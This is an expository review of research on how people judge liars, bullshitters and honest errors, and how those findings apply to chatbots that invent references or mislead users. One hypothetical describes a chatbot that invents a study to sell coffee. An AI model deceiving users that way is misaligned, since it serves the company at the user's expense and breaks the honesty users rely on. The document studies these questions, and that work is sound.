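# How people judge machines that make things up compared with machines that lie

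## What counts as a lie, bullshit or an honest error

Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words, and they sometimes state falsehoods. Some are slips like those in any reference book, and others are inventions, such as court rulings that no court issued. A machine might also state something that its own records contradict, to mislead the reader. Psychologists and experimental philosophers now run experiments on whether people believe such statements, whether they see an intention behind them, whom they blame and whether they keep trusting the machine. Much of the vocabulary comes from older work on how people judge one another.

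In everyday speech, people tend not to separate lies, bullshit and honest errors. Someone who catches a chatbot in a falsehood may complain that it lied, made something up or got something wrong, though each complaint assumes a different cause.

### The ordinary concept of lying

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying, but most start from the traditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) defines it roughly as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Under this definition, a lie can turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied because he believes this is untrue, even though the comrade turns out to be there. An honest error is a false statement from a speaker who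 was trying to get it right. A politician who sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied, even if the weapons do not exist.

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested whether ordinary speakers of English share this view. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, lists the three criteria they used:

- falsity: the statement is false;
- untruthfulness: the speaker believes the statement to be false;
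- intention to deceive: the speaker means to deceive the hearer by making it.

Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of criteria met and unmet. Someone who has eaten a cake and denies it meets all three. A nurse who mixes up two charts and tells the surgeon the wrong operation meets only the first. A girl who wants to skip a maths test tells her mother she is ill, then finds to her surprise that she has a fever. She thought her claim was false and meant to deceive, but it was true. Readers said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. The two answers combine into a score from 1 (very sure it was no lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for readers who could not say (Adha, 2020, *Indonesians do not believe in lying*).

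The blog hellog, in *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), reprints the pair's conclusion. In nineteen comparisons, they set a story beside another that had all the same elements and at least one more, and each time most readers gave the fuller story the higher score. Lying therefore seemed to be a matter of degree, with some cases clear and others doubtful. The speaker's disbelief counted most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity. Kneer reports that 70% of participants called a true statement a lie when the speaker disbelieved it and meant to deceive.

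That ranking has held up fairly well among English-speaking adults, though Kneer notes some evidence that a statement must actually be false to count as a lie. Philosophers also dispute the third criterion, because everyone present knows that a bald-faced lie is untrue. The ranking has held up less well elsewhere. Adha gave adapted versions of the eight stories to Indonesian speakers and analysed 102 responses. The four stories with a false statement each averaged at least 4.59, and the four with a true one each averaged at most 3.27. The story about the nurse averaged 4.59, compared with 1.94 to 2.97 among American, Arab and Hungarian respondents. In a later dissertation, Adha found that Chinese speakers also gave falsity the most weight, while Hungarians and Russians gave the most weight to the speaker's disbelief. People who give falsity the most weight can call a chatbot's wrong answer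 a lie without assuming anything about what the machine believes.

### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986, uses "bullshit" to mean a statement made with no regard for whether it is true. Liars and honest speakers, by contrast, both have a view of what is true and speak with it in mind. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think him a patriot. He hardly cares what they conclude about history, and he isn't trying to make them believe anything about it that he thinks false.

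Frankfurt separates bullshit from error with an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein answered with disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt grants that this is absurdly intolerant, but he thinks Wittgenstein was objecting to something other than a careless mistake, in which the speaker is still trying to describe something correctly. Pascal's fault, as Wittgenstein saw it, was that she was "not even trying".

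Liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar hides his attempt to lead us away from it, while the bullshitter hides that he doesn't much care whether his statement is true. This means that a person needs some belief about the facts to lie but not to bullshit, and that bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still fake because of how it was made.

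Frankfurt thought people tolerate bullshit better than lies, and left it to the reader to work out why. He also called it the greater enemy of truth, because a habit of saying whatever suits the moment can weaken a person's attention to the facts. Psychologists have since tested a related idea, the insidious bullshit hypothesis, which holds that people condemn bullshit less than lying even though it does more damage to what they believe.

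One reason bullshit could do more damage than a lie is that listeners may be able to infer less from it. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who likes to pass for an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If he claims three hours, anyone who knows the habit can infer that he slept longer, because he based his lie on the true number. If he instead has no idea how long he slept and just picks a low number, his claim gives listeners no information about his sleep. Landes allows that people can learn from bullshit, but only where they can check the matter for themselves.

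### One request, four answers

Suppose a student asks a coffee company's chatbot for a published study on whether coffee raises blood pressure. The table gives four possible replies and what we imagine goes on behind each one.

| The reply | What the chatbot represents | What it aims at | What it conceals | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It names a study finding coffee harmless, although its records show that no such study exists | That the study exists | A false belief in the student, which helps sell coffee | That its records contradict the reply | Lie |
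| It produces a plausible author, title and journal, with no regard for whether they match anything | That the study exists and that the reference rests on something | A reply that passes as a good answer | That the study's existence played no part in the reply | Bullshit |
| It finds a real study and gets the result wrong | What the study found | A correct report | Nothing | Honest error |
| It replies that it does not know of a study | That it has none to offer | An accurate account of what it has | Nothing | Admission of ignorance |

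The first two replies could be identical, word for word. The student looks for the reference, finds nothing, and can't tell from the text which of the two replies it was.

"Fabrication", the usual word for such a reference, does not settle the question either, because it means invented content that a model presents as fact and leaves the aim open. "Hallucination" is the more common word. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses it more broadly, for plausible AI output with fabricated or inaccurate content, which can arise without any human intent to deceive. This definition covers both the second and third replies. One of Shao's examples resembles the third, because the source existed but the system misreported what kind of source it was. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

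Frankfurt's explanation of why people bullshit fits the second reply fairly well. He thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about things they don't know. A chatbot that has to answer every question is often in that position, and it can avoid bullshitting by saying that it doesn't know, as in the fourth reply. That reply is honest only if it is true. If the chatbot had the study on file and said it didn't know in order to protect coffee sales, its reply would belong in the first row.

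### Whether a language model can bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that the second row of the table describes everything ChatGPT produces. The program estimates which words are likely to follow the text so far, picks one of the likelier candidates and repeats. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an essay for general readers in Scientific American, they conclude that nothing in this process checks whether the text is true. They reject "lie" because lying takes some concern with the truth. They reject "hallucination" because it implies that something that normally works has failed, as Macbeth's eyesight does when he sees a dagger in the air. When ChatGPT gave a lawyer fictitious cases for a brief in 2023, it was working the same way it does when the cases are real. On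 this view it bullshits even when it says true things, and nothing it produces belongs in the third row.

They divide bullshit into two kinds. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, calls it soft when someone simply produces an utterance without regard for the truth, and hard when there is also an attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise. The argument that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind runs by cases:

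1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths.
3. If it has some, its design directs them at convincing, humanlike text, which is a different goal from accuracy.
4. Either way, its output is indifferent to truth.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about whether the program produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. The program's function is to imitate human speech. If this function counts as an intention, then ChatGPT intends to pass for a speaker with beliefs and purposes, and so deceives people about its aims. The paper concedes that this argument depends on disputed views about minds.

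The obvious objection to step 2 is that a stone has no intention to convey truths either, and nobody accuses stones of bullshitting. Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise this themselves and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a stone, produces text that looks like assertion. That may be so, but then a lack of concern for truth matters less to what counts as bullshit than the definition suggests.

Critics argue that calling a language model's output bullshit is a category error, because Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who could attend to the truth but doesn't bother. According to *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, a post about a journal article replying to the Glasgow paper, Frankfurt's account presupposes an agent with beliefs, and language models are not agents of that kind. The post's author still finds the word useful for describing behaviour. In informal trials, the author asked two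 models what happened to Gaul after Rome conquered Julius Caesar. ChatGPT tended to question the premise, while DeepSeek gave a fluent answer that accepted it. The trials were not scored, so they are weak evidence of which model is worse. They do suggest that indifference to truth can be described as a behaviour, without supposing that anything in the machine fails to care.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) raises two further objections. The first is that bullshit needs an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing lines is indifferent to their truth but isn't bullshitting, because the actor has no such motive, and Routledge argues that a chatbot has none either. The second is that a model can track the truth without any interest in it. A compass has no interest in where north is, but it responds to the earth's magnetic field and so helps people find north. A model that completes "Shakespeare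 wrote Romeo and" with the right name tracks the truth in the same indirect way, well or badly depending on its training. A longer paper, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025), contends that earlier replies answered the Glasgow argument only partly or not on its own terms.

The compass objection seems the stronger of the two because it holds whether or not bullshit requires a motive. It also gets stronger as developers add web search and filters, since the claim that nothing checks the text fits a bare word predictor better than a system built around one. Shao credits these additions with improving accuracy, but not with ending fabrication.

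Other writers keep the word "bullshit" but change what it applies to. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats bullshit as a way of producing text, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. It rejects a definition based on the designers' intent and proposes a measure of the systems' indifference to truth.

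Researchers don't have to settle this dispute, or decide whether a model has beliefs, before studying how people judge chatbots. An experiment can test whether the student with the bogus reference thinks the chatbot meant to mislead, and trusts it less for that reason, even if the student is mistaken about machines. The dispute does matter for deciding whether the student's judgment is correct. Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry that treating programs as agents shifts blame away from programmers and users, and a survey can show that people blame the chatbot but not that it deserves the blame.

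Frankfurt admits that people often use "bullshit" as a general term of abuse, so an experimenter who asks participants whether a reply was bullshit may learn only that they disliked it. It is safer to describe a speaker who paid no attention to the truth and ask participants how they judge that speaker.

### Three grounds of trust

Psychologists who study trust commonly separate three grounds for it: ability (skill at the task), benevolence (concern for the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles that person finds acceptable). Someone might trust one of these and not another, as when a patient trusts a surgeon's ability but doubts her benevolence.

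A breach of trust can damage one ground for trust without damaging the others. It is a competence violation if people attribute it to lack of skill, and an integrity violation if they attribute it to dishonesty or bad principles. The same false reference can therefore be either, depending on how the student thinks it came about. The misreported study is most naturally a competence violation. The false reference that helps sell coffee is an integrity violation, and it also damages trust in benevolence because it benefits the company and harms the student. Even the admission of ignorance may slightly lower trust in the chatbot's ability while raising trust in its integrity.

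An invented reference is hard to classify. A student may conclude that the chatbot is bad at finding studies, or that it passes off guesses as knowledge, which is closer to a fault of character. The word used to describe the false output can influence which conclusion people draw. Landes objects that "hallucination", the technology companies' term, makes it sound like a defect in something that usually works. That explanation is about competence, whereas "bullshit" sounds more like an accusation about character.

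### What a vignette study can show

Researchers test most of these distinctions with vignettes, short stories that participants read and judge, with details varied between groups. In a typical study by Kneer, a hotel receptionist named Ken tells a guest that the manager is out, although he thinks she is in her office. Ken is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot, and the manager either is in her office or has slipped out without his knowledge. Kneer recruited 399 people online, randomly assigned each to one of the four versions, and kept the 333 who passed the checks. Because assignment was random, a reliable difference between the groups' answers must come from the detail that changed.

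The method is good at isolating one consideration at a time, which is almost never possible in real incidents. But readers of the story learn things they could not normally know. Kneer's participants know what Ken thinks because it is stated in the text, while a person using a real chatbot has only the reply on the screen. A study of this kind can therefore show how people would judge a lie once they knew it was one, but not whether they would notice it. The readers also have nothing at stake, and rating blame at 6 out of 7 is different from cancelling a subscription. Finally, participants asked "Did Ken lie?" might not have thought of lying on their own.

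Readers also fill in what the story leaves open. Coleman and Kay meant their story about a nurse to be a pure case of error, in which she says something false without disbelieving it or wishing to deceive anyone. But the story mentions that she is anxious to keep her job, and some of Adha's Indonesian respondents commented that she had pretended to know the answer when she did not. They were judging something much closer to bullshit than to an honest mistake.

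## How people judge human liars and bullshitters

Predictions about how people will react to a chatbot that makes things up start from experiments on human speakers. Several of these experiments test the insidious bullshit hypothesis, which says that people condemn bullshit less than lying and that bullshit does more damage to their beliefs. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because people might judge a bullshitter leniently and also ignore everything he tells them, in which case their leniency would do little harm.

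### Whether people condemn bullshit less

John Petrocelli, a social psychologist at Wake Forest University, has run many of the experiments on the hypothesis. In 2021 he and two colleagues published one experiment on each claim. The first used a scenario about lying and another about bullshitting, and participants judged the bullshitting less negatively.

To find out why, the researchers had shown both scenarios to 25 college students and asked whether bullshitting is as bad or harmful as lying, and why. From the answers they wrote nine possible explanations of the speaker's behaviour for use in the experiment. Three of them helped explain the milder verdict: ignorance, dishonesty and the expression of an opinion.

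Psychologists call a step between a cause and its effect a mediator. Perceived dishonesty is a mediator if people see the liar as more dishonest than the bullshitter, and if those who see a speaker as more dishonest also judge him more harshly. Multiplying the sizes of these two relationships estimates how much of the difference in judgment is due to perceived dishonesty. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, because researchers can decide which scenario someone reads but not how dishonest the speaker will seem. A reader who already dislikes the liar may call him dishonest for that reason.

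The most likely interpretation of the three mediators is that people see a bullshitter as someone who doesn't know better and is only giving an opinion, and a liar as someone who knows the facts and hides them. They would therefore doubt the bullshitter's ability and the liar's integrity. If people judge machines the same way, they should be more lenient with a chatbot that invents a reference because it has no real one than with one that conceals information in its records.

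Later tests of whether people judge bullshitters more mildly than liars have had mixed results. Curran (2024), in *CONSIDERING THE SOURCE OF DECEPTION*, a master's-length project on social media posts supervised by Petrocelli, the hypothesis's main proponent, found significant support in two studies with 238 and 512 participants. Mtengwana (2025), in *Evaluating the social perceptions of bullshit versus lying*, a thesis from the University of South Africa, found the effect among 216 participants but did not replicate it among 190. A sample of that size can easily miss a modest difference, so one failure doesn't refute the hypothesis. It still deserves some weight because Mtengwana, unlike Curran, did not work with Petrocelli.

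Neither thesis found that the speaker's identity made much difference. In Curran's studies, it did not matter whether the person posting belonged to the participant's own group. Mtengwana found in a third study, with 180 participants, that neither the group nor the social status of a bullshitter affected how receptive people were to pseudo-profound statements, which are vague sentences that sound deep.

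### Belief in a known liar and a known bullshitter

In the second experiment of 2021, bullshit had a stronger effect than lies on what participants believed to be true and on the attitudes they formed towards unfamiliar things.

Petrocelli returned to the question with Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran in *When fools have greater influence than liars*, which reports three experiments. Dolan (2026) describes them in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, an article for the news site PsyPost that includes an interview with Petrocelli. In the first experiment, 204 undergraduates used an 11-point scale to rate how likely each of 42 statements was to be true. Half of the statements were false. The researchers attributed the statements to an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter, and explained the difference between the last two. Students believed the average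 person most, the bullshitter less and the liar least.

Believing a bullshitter more readily than a liar need not be gullible, because a perfectly careful reader would do the same. Petrocelli writes on his faculty page, Wake Forest University's *John Petrocelli*, that a bullshitter may be correct but wouldn't know it. A bullshitter's claim is therefore no evidence either way, while a liar's claim is evidence that the statement is false, because the liar picks statements he believes to be false.

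We can calculate the difference with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. If a reader thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false, the odds that it is true are 1 to 1. When the reader learns who made the statement, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the chance that this speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that he would make it if it were false. The table gives the new odds for three speakers. We assume that the honest speaker is right four times in five, and that the liar knows just as much but always asserts the opposite of what he believes.

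| Speaker | Ratio | New odds of truth | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Bullshitter | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Liar | 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This explanation, rational discounting, accounts for the order of the ratings in the first experiment without assuming any weakness in the students' reasoning, and probably for much of the extra influence of bullshit on belief found in 2021. Landes's example of the friend who understates his sleep relies on the same reasoning.

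The explanation also affects what should count as damage. Half of the 42 statements were true, so a student who trusts the bullshitter more than the liar gets closer to the truth on 21 of them and further from it on the other 21. Students would be worse informed if the gap between their ratings of true and false statements shrank, but not if they simply rated every statement higher. *Bullshitting and bullibility* (2024), a review of this field, uses "bullibility" to mean consistently failing to tell bullshit from other talk despite social cues that it is bullshit. Someone who hears that the speaker is a bullshitter and judges his claims equally likely to be true or false has used the cue correctly.

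The bullshitter in the table is idealised. Real bullshitters may prefer claims that sound right, and such claims are probably true a little more often than chance. A language model trained on a lot of accurate text can be right far more often than that, even if it has no regard for the truth in Frankfurt's sense, so how much to believe its statements should depend on how often it has been right.

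### The pizza advertisement

People often learn that an advertiser is unreliable only after they have seen its advertisement. In a 2023 study by Petrocelli and his colleagues, participants read an advertisement for a fictitious gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was either a known liar or a known bullshitter. Two weeks later, according to Dolan, those told the advertiser was a bullshitter had a more positive attitude to the pizza than those told it was a liar.

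The study looked for a sleeper effect, in which a message that people first discount becomes more persuasive over time. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which examines warnings on fake news, explains that the link in memory between the message and the reason to disbelieve it weakens. When people recall the message later, they may once again treat it as true.

Petrocelli's group also proposed that people differ in how readily they dismiss lies and bullshit, which they call "dismissal readiness". They found that people more easily reject a known lie entirely than a piece of bullshit. This may be because a known lie has already been judged false, while a claim that nobody checked could still turn out to be right, so a reader may disregard it for now without rejecting it.

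It is less clear how much of the difference at two weeks arose during those two weeks. Dolan reports that the bullshitter's influence grew. But the conference abstract *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2022) reports more extreme attitudes, in line with the message, both immediately and after the delay. Some of the bullshitter's advantage therefore existed before people had time to forget anything.

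Rational discounting can explain that early part. A known liar's praise is evidence that the pizza is bad, but a bullshitter's praise is no evidence either way, so it should leave readers with the opinion they would have had without the advertisement. If it influenced them beyond this, they would like the pizza more than people who had never seen the advertisement.

The growth over the two weeks needs a different explanation, since nobody learned anything new about the pizza in that time. A reader who remembers the praise but forgets its source might still be reasoning sensibly from what he remembers, but he has lost the information he most needed. Explaining more carefully what bullshit is may not limit the harm, because the problem is one of memory.

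### What repetition adds

People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* traces it to a study by Hasher and colleagues, in which participants rated the truth of trivia statements over several sessions. Some statements were repeated across sessions, and others appeared only once. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer, whether or not they were true.

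Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people judged repeated statements to be truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, which is a small effect. That figure is corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, which may be a sign that studies with null results went unpublished. Earlier work that they review found the effect even when people had relevant knowledge or stood to gain from being accurate.

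Repetition can make people believe a statement more, and the usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which someone takes in a statement. A second reading is easier than the first, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Another explanation is that repetition strengthens the links between the statement's concepts in memory, so it seems to fit better with what the person already knows. Both explanations can be right, and neither requires trust in the speaker. Repetition is therefore useful for testing the insidious bullshit hypothesis, because it can raise belief in a claim even when the source gives people no reason to accept it.

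The second experiment in the 2026 set, with 293 students, combined repetition with information about the source. Dolan describes these steps:

1. Students read 66 statements and rated how interesting each one was. Some statements appeared once and others twice.
2. One group learned that the author had instructions to include some obvious lies. Another learned that the author had instructions to include statements with no regard for the truth. A third group served as a control.
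3. Half of the students received their warning before reading any statements, and the other half only afterwards.
4. All of them then rated the truth of 88 statements on a six-point scale. Some of these were new and the rest came from the first step.

Petrocelli calls the control group's claims honest, so they are the closest equivalent to honest error in this design. The results depended heavily on when the warning came.

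| What the warning was about | Warning before reading | Warning after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Effect of repetition largely gone | Belief in false statements corrected downward |
| Lies | Effect of repetition largely gone | Belief in false statements corrected downward |
| Bullshit | Effect of repetition largely gone | Effect of repetition persisted, and was the largest in the experiment |

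Students could have treated the two differently because they assumed that a liar's list contains more falsehoods than a bullshitter's. In the third experiment, with 318 students, the researchers tried to rule this out by telling each group that exactly half of the statements were false, lies or bullshit, depending on the group. The steps were otherwise nearly the same, and the same pattern appeared.

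### Why the late warning worked for lies

A student who is warned about an author only after reading the author's statements will still find them easier to read the second time, but the warning can change how he interprets that ease. If he learns that the author was lying, he can distrust the statements that feel familiar and lower his ratings of their truth. If he learns instead that the author had no regard for the truth, he doesn't know which way to adjust his ratings, because a statement that feels true might be true and the warning is not evidence against it.

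Other experiments make this plausible. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the illusory truth effect reversed once participants had come to associate ease of processing with falsehood. They also cite a comparison in which marking false information as disputed by a fact-checker had little impact on the effect, but an explicit label such as "false" eliminated it. "Disputed" resembles "bullshit" because readers learn from either label that they should be careful, but not whether the claim is true.

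Their pooled results are consistent with this. When studies cued participants during the first reading that a statement was false, repetition lowered its credibility by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. Some cues were about the source, such as a rule that every statement spoken by a female voice was false, and with these the average drop was 0.73 standard deviations. That estimate is based on 16 results and is not adjusted for other differences between the studies. Still, a source whose statements are reliably false is very similar to the liar in Petrocelli's experiments, while a bullshitter's statements are not reliably false.

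An early warning can work differently, by changing how people first read a statement. In the 2026 experiments, students without a warning were deciding whether each statement was interesting and had little reason to ask if it was true. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 in studies where the first task had nothing to do with truth, but only 0.10 where participants judged the truth of each statement straight away. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) likewise concludes that warnings make people more sceptical when they first read a statement, and that this reduces the boost from repetition. Someone who reads "no regard for the truth" before starting can check each claim against what they know. This works equally well for lies and bullshit, which would explain why the results in the first column look the same.

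### What rational discounting leaves unexplained

Rational discounting accounts for part of this pattern too, but how much depends on who the students thought wrote the new statements. If they thought the same person had written all 88, learning that he was a liar should lower their ratings of new and repeated statements equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. If they thought he had written only the statements from the first step, the downward correction for lies makes good sense, because recognising a statement would be evidence that it came from the liar, and a careful reader would rate it below the new ones.

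Under either assumption, a careful reader should not rate repeated bullshit above new statements. Recognising that a claim comes from someone indifferent to the truth gives no reason to doubt or believe it. The effect persisted even after a late warning, which is the best evidence in the set for something insidious about bullshit, because repetition changed students' beliefs when they had learned nothing that could justify the change.

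Rational discounting of the source doesn't easily explain the role of timing either. Learning that the author had no regard for the truth should lead readers to discount the text equally, whether they learn it before or after reading. Yet the early warning largely removed the effect, and the late one did not. It may be rational to read more attentively after a warning, but then the benefit comes from the extra attention rather than from discounting the source.

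Some of the difference may be an artifact of the rating scale. According to *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements*, a registered replication report, the same psychological effect can look smaller for statements that people already find implausible, because their ratings start further from the middle of the scale. If repetition doubles the odds a reader gives to a statement, a statement at 50% rises to 67%, a gain of 17 points, while one at 10% rises only to 18%, a gain of 8. If the lie label pushed ratings towards the bottom of the scale, repetition would seem to do less for lies than for bullshit even though it worked equally well on both. This can't explain all of the difference, because it accounts for a smaller rise in ratings but not a fall, and the control group's ratings also fell with no accusation of lying to lower them.

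The third experiment may not have controlled for the base rate of false statements, although Petrocelli describes it as doing so. On Dolan's wording, one group heard that half of the statements were lies and another heard that half were bullshit, which can be true. If the other statements were accurate and the bullshit happened to be right half the time, half of the first group's list would be false but only a quarter of the second's. Students in the bullshit group might then have had good reason to give higher ratings overall, unless the definitions they received removed this difference.

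But a more generous view of the whole list would raise ratings of new and repeated statements alike, so it does not explain why repetition made such a difference in that group. Ye and colleagues also found no sign that the share of true statements in a study affects the size of the illusory truth effect. They looked at the actual share, not what participants were told about it, so their finding supports Petrocelli's reading only indirectly.

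Other work on warnings is a better reason for caution. Across the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, warning people that some statements might be false made no reliable difference to the illusory truth effect, either before the first reading (0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without) or before the final ratings (0.38 and 0.37). Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe earlier studies in which telling participants about the effect and urging them to resist it weakened it modestly but did not remove it. A warning that nearly abolishes the effect is therefore unusual. A late warning that reverses it is also unusual, except where people learn that particular statements or sources are false. Dolan gives the direction of the 2026 results but not their size, and a laboratory with no stake in the hypothesis has good reason to repeat them.

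### From labelled sources to real ones

In the 2026 experiments, the researchers told participants what kind of speaker they were dealing with. Petrocelli acknowledges in the interview with Dolan that the findings strictly concern the effects of a label and the expectations that come with it, and he says future work needs bullshit that speakers actually produce. He doesn't think the rude word explains the results, since they held up when the third experiment carefully spelled out the author's instructions. That is reassuring about the wording, but participants still did not have to spot the bullshit themselves.

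These experiments support the claim that once people know what a speaker is, they discard less of what a bullshitter told them than of what a liar told them. That is narrower than the claim that bullshit does more damage than lying, because the liar loses influence only when he is exposed. People who don't suspect a liar believe him as much as they believe an honest speaker, and each of his lies is something he thinks is false, often on a subject where he profits from the listener's mistake. They believe an unsuspected bullshitter just as much, but some of what he says will be true. Petrocelli draws a similar limit, describing the illusory truth effect as one specific form of insidiousness and not a test of everything Frankfurt said about public discourse.

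The narrower claim is still useful for thinking about chatbots, whose users often know that the machine can make things up. If the results carry over, a general warning about unreliable answers should help more at the start of a conversation than at the end. Afterwards, telling users that a particular reference does not exist should help more than reminding them that the system sometimes invents references, because only the specific correction tells them which way to correct their belief.

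All 815 participants in the 2026 set were students, and the items were trivia-style statements that few people feel strongly about. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists studies that found the illusory truth effect for other material too, including rumours, opinions, product claims and health information. The effect may be weaker outside trivia, as Ye and colleagues put it at 0.17 for headlines and 0.41 for standard statements. It is not known whether the difference between lies and bullshit holds for political or medical claims. Petrocelli expects that people's wish to believe certain things could make that difference larger or smaller.

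Petrocelli's earlier work suggests how researchers might collect real bullshit for such a test. *The results are in from the first study of what encourages...* (Jarrett, 2018) describes an experiment in which nearly 600 people online read that a man named Jim had withdrawn from a city council race, and then listed possible reasons. Some had received 13 facts about Jim beforehand and others none. Some were free to give no reasons, and some expected judges who knew Jim very well to score their answers. Participants later rated how much they had cared about evidence while answering, and the less they had cared, the more Petrocelli counted the answer as bullshit.

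People bullshitted more when they knew nothing about Jim and when they felt obliged to offer an opinion. Uninformed participants who felt this obligation bullshitted a lot even if they expected their audience to know better. In a follow-up, participants justified their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Those who expected a sociology professor with opposing views to read their arguments admitted to less bullshit than those who expected the professor to agree or who heard nothing about a professor.

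A researcher could show answers like these to new readers, without labels, and test whether they notice the bullshit and how harshly they judge it. But the researcher would first need to know which answers are bullshit. Petrocelli relied on the writers' own reports, and Jarrett objects that nobody else assessed the answers. People who are careless with evidence may not be good judges of how much attention they paid to it.

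## How far people believe a confident machine before they learn it was wrong

Unlike most participants in the experiments on human speakers, chatbot users are not told that a source is a liar or a bullshitter. Someone who believes an invented reference has no reason to blame anyone until they notice it is false, but repeating the reference or acting on it can cause harm before then.

Researchers measure belief at this stage in three ways. Stated trust is what people say about a system in a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do with its answers, such as accepting them without checking or betting money on them. Accuracy is how often their final answers are right. A person can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a student may call a chatbot untrustworthy but still copy its answer, which makes her more accurate if the answer is right.

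### Who checks the answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured reliance and accuracy among 199 people. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, so the researchers did not depend on people's memory of what they had checked.

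Most participants either always checked or never did: 82 people opened at least one non-AI page for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more generally checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. But they were poor judges of that difficulty, and some rejected correct answers because they assumed the chatbot could not have known them.

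Everyday users probably check less than this, because the experiment put a search button under every question and paid participants a small amount for each answer. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This removed careless participants, but perhaps also some of the most trusting ones.

Some participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same information as the neutral version. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer. It did not significantly reduce their accuracy on those questions, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's answer often picked another wrong option. Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy, but the researchers had deliberately picked questions with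 confusing search results, so checking may work better on easier ones.

### Explanations and false trust

People who can't check an answer may judge it by the explanation that comes with it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people spot mistakes. They define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judges correct. Someone who judges ten answers correct when four are wrong has a false trust of 40%. This measures the accuracy of people's judgments, not their attitude to the machine.

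The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from a demanding Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that generates a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, and each group saw different material with the answers.

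| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Guessing at random would give a false trust of about 50%, so none of the groups did well. By Palod and colleagues' own definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments raised it. Because half of the answers were right, false trust equals the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by the sum of the acceptance rates for wrong and right answers. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and acceptance of right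 answers by about 14, so false trust fell.

The share of wrong answers accepted is a better guide to how much harm an explanation might do. Only the one-sided argument did worse than no explanation on that measure, and arguments on both sides did best. Participants who saw both sides accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as those who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right, so seeing both sides did not simply make people more suspicious.

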